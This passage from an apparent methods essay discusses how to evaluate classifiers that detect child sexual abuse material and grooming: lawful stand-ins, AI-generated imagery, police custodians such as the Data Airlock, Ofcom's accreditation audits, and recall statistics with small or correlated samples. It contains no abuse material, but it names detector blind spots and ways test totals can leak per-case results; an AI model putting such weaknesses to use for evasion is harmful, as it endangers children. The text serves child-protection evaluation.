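The overall recall of 94% also doesn't show how well the classifier detects confirmed CSAM. Of the 292,552 paths counted as harmful, only 33,901 belonged to confirmed CSAM. Most of the others belonged to a category for exploitative material or people whose age was hard to determine. If all the misses were confirmed CSAM, the classifier would have missed 52% of it. There is no reason to expect such an extreme pattern, but separate figures for each category would rule it out. On harmless paths from other sources, the false positive rate was 0.5% to 1%, which would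 mean 2,500 to 5,000 false alarms on a drive with 500,000 harmless files.

Scene recognition and self-supervised learning support a more modest case against Kale and colleagues. They let developers do most of the training on lawful images and then adapt the result with a few real ones. With ten labelled images, half of them showing abuse, the scene program reached 65.4% accuracy on RCPD. Ernesto and colleagues used the same scene model and a final program with many more real labels, and reached a balanced accuracy of 85.7%. The methods differ, so the extra labels may not account for the whole gain, but the result from ten images clearly wasn't the limit.

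These methods can therefore reduce how much offender data a developer needs for training, which helps where rules restrict the use of that data. Coelho and colleagues note, for example, that the UK government forbids anyone, even police, to train models on its Child Abuse Image Database. Classifiers still need to be tested on real images. The scene program looked adequate until the police ran it, and Coelho and colleagues discourage evaluation on proxies alone.

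### Machine-made images

Existing benchmarks can't show how well classifiers detect AI-generated abuse images. RCPD was completed before the public had image generators that could produce realistic people on request, so even a result published in 2026 measures recall on older photographs. Police collections include drawings and computer animation, and Coelho and colleagues' scene program distinguished drawings from other material well. But that doesn't show how a classifier would handle an image meant to look like a photograph.

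A developer can lawfully test the parts of a detector separately on generated images. A program that recognises children should recognise them in generated pictures of birthday parties, and a pornography detector should recognise generated pornography of adults who don't exist. If recall is much lower than on comparable photographs, the developer has found a weakness. But good results on both tests wouldn't show that the parts together detect abuse imagery, and the developer can't legally generate the images needed to test that.

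Age is also harder to define in generated images. Someone in a photograph had a particular age when it was taken, even if the investigator doesn't know it, but a generated person has no actual age and can have features typical of different ages. Annotators can label only how old the person looks, so two careful annotators may disagree without either making a factual mistake.

The experiment by Creţu and colleagues with children wearing glasses tests whether a generator can combine two concepts after its developer has tried to remove one of them. It can't show whether a classifier would detect the harmful combination, because a classifier that easily recognises glasses may still miss abuse.

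Lawful generated images may also differ technically from the ones offenders make. Kale and colleagues report that offenders use software on their own computers to train open-source generators further on abuse images. A developer's test images come from generators without that training, so a classifier that does well on them may still fail on an offender's output.

A police force or hotline could measure recall on AI-generated images it has already received, and report it separately from recall on photographs. Even with only 100 such images, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points, small enough to reveal a large drop. The organization would have to repeat the test as new generators appear.

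## How can real material be used without the tester holding it?

A developer who can't lawfully hold abuse images can send a classifier to a custodian that can, such as a police force or an authorised hotline. The custodian runs the classifier on its own collection and returns only totals, such as the number of abuse images flagged and the number missed. Without this help, the developer can't measure recall. *Computer vision-based CSAM screening* describes a tool whose makers used no real abuse images, so they could report only its speed and false alarms.

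### Sending the classifier to the images

Rolan, Dalins and Wilson (2022), in *The Data Airlock*, describe a system that lets outside researchers train and test models on images held by the Australian Federal Police. A job goes through six steps:

1. The researcher uploads the code through a website.
2. Police data scientists read the code and look for anything that could copy images out, deliberately or by accident.
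3. If they approve the code, they sign it digitally on a separate computer, so that the system can detect any later change.
4. The system checks the signature, starts the code in an isolated environment and gives it access to the images with credentials that work only once.
5. When the job ends, the system cuts off the access and deletes the temporary files.
6. Police staff inspect the results for traces of the images, then release them to the researcher.

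The researcher can't intervene while a job is running, so even a small bug may require another round of inspection. Staff did all the inspections by hand, and the server ran one job at a time. Monash University's *Over-exposed* had announced the Airlock as a system for researchers around the world, but the first version wasn't designed for several organisations. When the university's laboratory became a research centre, InnovationAus still listed the Airlock as under development.

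Other custodians use simpler arrangements. In *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022), an expert from Brazil's Federal Police handled all the sensitive images in RCPD and spot-checked the programs' output. The researchers promised that neither the images nor the data on individual images would leave the police's servers. Gutfeter and colleagues could start programs themselves on the Polish hotline's isolated server and look at the lawful images in its collection, but not the illegal ones.

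A developer who can't see the test material learns less from the classifier's mistakes. When an early version of the Polish classifier raised false alarms on public photographs, the researchers could see that many were close-ups of hands or showed people eating. They added more ordinary photographs to the training data, which removed these errors. They couldn't examine the abuse images that the classifier missed. A developer in this position has to rely on the custodian to explain the misses.

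Laranjeira and colleagues propose that custodians also publish a statistical description of their collections. They ran existing programs on RCPD to estimate people's ages, recognise objects and scenes, and measure brightness. They released only summaries of the results. For example, most of the images were taken indoors, and teddy bears appeared more often in abuse images than in the others. A developer could use such a description to check whether lawful stand-ins have a similar mix of settings.

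The programs also make mistakes. One wrongly listed ice floes among the most common scenes in RCPD. Someone who can't see the images might have guessed that this was an error, but would be unlikely to notice if a program had mistaken hotel rooms for bedrooms.

### Why Ofcom chose audits

The UK considered testing detectors on real material at national scale. Ofcom can order a platform to use accredited software against CSAM or terrorist content, so someone has to decide which software is accurate enough. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written by the consultancy PUBLIC, compares three ways to test such software. Ofcom could run the software in its own secure environment, hire another organisation to do so, or let developers connect to the test items from their own systems. The last option raises serious legal and safeguarding problems for CSAM.

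PUBLIC estimated that a scheme with independent testing would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million to set up, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for one that only audits developers' evidence. It expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period. It found no single organisation that could run the whole scheme, and interviewees pointed out that many of the qualified experts already work for large platforms or vendors.

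Ofcom chose the audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The government published the final standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September. The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) scores each of a developer's answers 0, 1 or 5 points and requires at least 80% of the available points for evidence on performance. The 80% threshold applies to the score for that evidence, not to the technology's recall. In Ofcom's accompanying sample questions, the only mandatory measure is the false positive rate, which a developer can estimate without any real abuse material.

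Developers may need some outside testing anyway. To reach 80% on the five sample questions about performance, a developer would need full marks on at least four. For two of the five, the description of a full-mark answer includes independent evaluation, so the developer would have to meet at least one of those descriptions. But the evaluator needn't be a custodian, and neither description requires the test items to be real.

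The draft also exempts developers who had no access to their data from some requirements, such as providing evidence on bias, if they can explain why they have none. It still requires test data to represent the harm, and a statistical description like the one Laranjeira and colleagues produced could help a developer meet that requirement.

### What can go wrong at a custodian

Outsiders can't check the labels. Laranjeira and colleagues cite research in which police experts often disagreed about whether a picture was indecent and how old the person in it was. Gutfeter and colleagues assumed that some of the hotline's labels were wrong. Rolan and colleagues wanted a formal way for researchers to report suspicious labels, because such errors are hard to detect without seeing the images. A custodian could have two officers separately label a random sample, then publish how often they agree.

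Even correct labels can depend on information that the classifier doesn't have. Police often judge an ambiguous picture by the other pictures on the same device. If a classifier is given one picture at a time, some of its misses will be cases that an officer couldn't have decided from that picture alone. The custodian should count these separately, because the developer can't fix them by improving the model.

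A custodian's collection may also be old or otherwise unrepresentative. The people pictured in RCPD are overwhelmingly light-skinned, although most reported victims of child sexual abuse in Brazil are black and brown girls. Forensic experts told Laranjeira and colleagues that most material seized in Brazil appears to come from abroad. RCPD may therefore represent what Brazilian police find on suspects' computers, but a classifier's recall on it may be a poor guide to recall on images of Brazilian children.

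The harmless images can be unusual too. Of the 2,770 images in the Polish test that weren't sexually explicit, 1,206 contained nudity or soft erotica, because people had reported many of them to the hotline. A false positive rate measured on these images would be higher than the rate on an ordinary photo service.

Another problem is that the data used to train a classifier at one custodian may overlap with another custodian's test set, because the same abuse images circulate for years and end up with many police forces. The two custodians could compare hashes and remove the shared images before the test.

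Test results can leak information about the images. Rolan and colleagues note that an attacker who can't see inside a model may still be able to reconstruct its training data by sending many carefully chosen queries and analyzing the confidence scores. Laranjeira and colleagues withheld the detailed numerical descriptions that image models produce, because someone might use them to generate similar images. A test needs to return much less detail than that, but even totals can reveal results for individual cases. If a developer asks for recall on all images and then on all except those from one case, the developer can work out the result for that case from the difference. Custodians can prevent this by fixing the categories in advance and refusing to report on very small groups.

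The Data Airlock also returned trained models and relied on trusted researchers not to pass them on. Coelho and colleagues avoided that risk by not training any of their final model's weights on abuse images.

Repeated testing can inflate scores without leaking any images. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a classifier, each with a true recall of 70%, to be tested on 50 abuse images. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the highest score will probably be about 85% by chance. The developer may honestly believe that this version is better. A custodian can limit the number of attempts or keep some images for a single final test.

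Finally, the custodian may have an interest in the result. The Polish hotline belongs to the research institute that was building the classifier. In Australia, one of the laboratory's directors is a federal agent, and the models developed through the Airlock were for the police's own use. Such custodians choose the images, the labels and the threshold, and may be reluctant to publish a failure. This doesn't make their results wrong, and people who will rely on a tool have good reason to want it to work. Still, they could commit to the sample and the threshold before the test, and ask a second custodian to repeat it.

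### What 50 real items can show

A custodian may have time to label only a few recent items, but even a small sample can reveal a large error in the recall estimated from stand-ins. Suppose a classifier catches 92% of stand-ins but only 35 of 50 real items (70%). If the sample is fair, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on real material is about 56% to 81%, well below 92%. A classifier with 92% recall would miss 15 or more of 50 items only about once in 200,000 such tests.

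A sample of 50 is too small to show exactly how bad the classifier is. With 350 caught out of 500, recall is again 70%, but the interval narrows to between 66% and 74%. Ten times as many items make the interval only about a third as wide, so the first 50 are by far the most useful. A tester who wants to know whether the stand-ins are badly misleading can stop at 50, but one choosing between classifiers with recalls of 70% and 75% needs many more.

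These intervals assume that the items are independent. Gutfeter and colleagues found that near-duplicates in the hotline's collection often showed the same people in different clothes, or frames from one video, and they removed them. A classifier that misses one such picture will often miss the others. If the 500 items came from 50 series of ten pictures, and results within a series had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth only about 91 independent items:

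500 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 91

The interval would then run from about 60% to 78%. A custodian with limited time should therefore label only a few pictures from each of many cases.

A confidence interval does not correct for biased selection. If another detector found the 50 items, they leave out whatever that detector misses, and adding 450 more from the same source would only narrow the interval around a biased estimate.

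### Estimating recall from live traffic

A platform can hold its own traffic, have its reviewers check samples, and report the totals, so outsiders don't need to see any messages.

Suppose that a classifier flags 2,000 of a million messages. Reviewers check 500 of the flagged messages at random and find that 200 are harmful. That is 40%, so the classifier caught about 800 harmful messages. They also check 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged messages and find four harmful ones, which suggests that it missed about 400. The estimated recall is

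800 / (800 + 400) ≈ 67%.

Despite the 10,500 checks, this estimate is very uncertain because the number of misses is based on only four messages. Finding four is consistent with a true total of about 110 to 1,020 missed messages. This uncertainty alone means recall could be anywhere from 44% to 88%. Even if reviewers checked 40,000 unflagged messages and found 16 harmful ones, recall could still be anywhere from 55% to 78%.

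Reviewers' mistakes also matter a lot when harm is so rare. If they mislabeled one in 1,000 harmless messages as harmful, they would report about ten false misses along with the four real ones, and the recall estimate would drop to about 36%. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

Sampling by score makes better use of the reviewers' time. A harmful message that the classifier missed will often have a score just below the threshold, so reviewers can check a larger share of the messages there. The tester divides the unflagged messages into bands by score and adds up the estimates:

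missed messages = Σ (messages in the band × harmful messages found / messages checked)

Suppose reviewers check 2,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages and find 40 harmful ones, then check 8,000 of the other 978,000 and find none. The estimate is again 400 missed messages and a recall of 67%, from the same 10,000 checks. But the range for recall is now roughly 48% to 74%, because finding 40 harmful messages gives a much steadier estimate than finding four.

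Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring messages. Even if reviewers check 8,000 of them and find none harmful, about 450 of the 978,000 could still be harmful. Checking almost only messages near the threshold would be a mistake, because abuse in an unfamiliar code may get a very low score. If reviewers checked only 500 low-scoring messages and found none harmful, more than 7,000 harmful messages could remain undetected.

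### Correcting a machine's labels

Reviewers can also get help from a language model that labels messages. The model will make mistakes, but a method called prediction-powered inference, which statisticians published in 2023, uses a smaller set of human labels to correct for them. To estimate the share of harmful messages in a large collection, the tester calculates

(1/N) × Σ g(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) × Σ (yⱼ − g(xⱼ)).

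Here g is the machine's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and y is the human label. The first part is the share of all N messages that the machine labels harmful. The second part is the average of y − g over the n messages that people have checked. If the machine labels too many messages harmful, the second part is negative and lowers the estimate.

In the earlier example of 20,000 messages just below the threshold, the machine labels 500 as harmful, or 2.5%. People check a random 2,000 of the messages and judge 40 to be harmful. Among these 2,000, the machine labels 12 harmless messages as harmful and misses two harmful ones, so the correction is (2 − 12)/2,000, or −0.5 percentage points. The corrected share is 2%, or 400 messages.

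The human labels alone would also have given an estimate of 400, but with a margin of error of about 123 messages. Using the machine as well reduces the margin to about 73. Without it, reviewers would have had to check roughly 5,600 messages to get the same margin.

The gain depends on how good the machine is. If its labels are poor, the combined estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. A later version of the method therefore gives the machine's labels a weight, λ:

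(1/n) × Σ yⱼ + λ × [(1/N) × Σ g(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ g(xⱼ)]

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves the machine out. The method also helps little with the 978,000 low-scoring messages, where the main worry is harm that neither the machine nor the reviewers have found.

Prediction-powered inference might seem to allow testers to combine many invented messages with a few real ones. It doesn't. It corrects machine-made labels on real messages, and the messages that people check must be a random sample from the same population as the rest. If the N messages are invented and the n messages are real, the formula on average gives

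true share + (share the machine calls harmful among invented messages − share it calls harmful among real ones).

If the machine labels 10% of the invented messages harmful and 2.5% of the real ones, the estimate will be 7.5 percentage points too high, which in the example means 9.5% instead of 2%. Adding more invented messages would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The same bias arises if the N messages come from a platform and people check only messages from police cases.

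### Measuring how alike stand-ins and real items are

A tester can also directly measure how closely stand-ins resemble real items by training a second classifier to tell them apart. The tester mixes harmful stand-ins with real harmful items, trains the second classifier on half of the mix and tests it on the other half. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart. If the real items are illegal for the tester to hold, the custodian has to run this test too.

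The result can limit how much any misuse classifier's recall could differ between stand-ins and real items. Suppose that 20% of the real items use a code that no stand-in contains, and the rest are indistinguishable from the stand-ins. In an evenly mixed set, the best possible method would label items with the code as real and all others as stand-ins, and would get 60% right. In general, if the best possible accuracy on such a set is a, recall can differ by at most 2a − 1, which is 20 percentage points in this example.

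Nobody knows the best possible accuracy, and a trained classifier shows only that the items are at least as different as it can detect. A high score is good evidence of a difference, but a low score may only mean that the second classifier is weak or had too few examples. If half of 50 real items were used for training, the test might compare the other 25 with 25 stand-ins, and an AUC of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.16.

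A difference may also be irrelevant to the misuse classifier, as with the studio wall. Testers can remove some obvious clues first, for example by saving all the pictures in the same format. They can also give the second classifier only the features that the misuse classifier uses. But even if the stand-ins and real items match on those features, the custodian still has to check that the real items are labelled correctly, because the likeness test doesn't use labels.

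I would use this test mainly to improve the stand-ins. The real items that the second classifier identifies most confidently are worth reading first, because they may show what the scriptwriters left out. An officer at a custodian can read them and describe the missing pattern in general terms, such as "the offender already knows the child's school". The scores can also be used for importance weighting.

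### What to report

A report on a mixed test set should describe the stand-ins and the real material separately. This invented example is for a grooming classifier:

| | Stand-ins | Real material |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,000 chats written by adult volunteers | 50 chats between offenders and children, held by a police force |
| Consent | Volunteers agreed to testing and to sharing with other laboratories | None; police ran the test and released only totals |
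| Date | Written in March 2026 | Sent between 2021 and 2025 |
| Coverage | Six kinds of approach, in English; no blackmail | Convicted offenders only, one per chat, in English; nine chats include blackmail |
| Labels | The writers' instructions, checked by two readers | Investigators who knew the whole case |
| Caught | 920 of 1,000 | 35 of 50 |
| Recall, with 95% interval | 92% (90% to 94%) | 70% (56% to 81%) |

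The report should also give the threshold, the false positive rate with its interval, the source of the harmless chats, and the number of earlier versions the developer had tested on the same items. It should state whether the custodian sells or uses the classifier.

The two recall figures shouldn't be combined. The classifier caught 955 of all 1,050 chats, or 91%, but that figure is high only because the test contains 20 times as many stand-ins as real chats. With 50 of each, the same recalls would average 81%.
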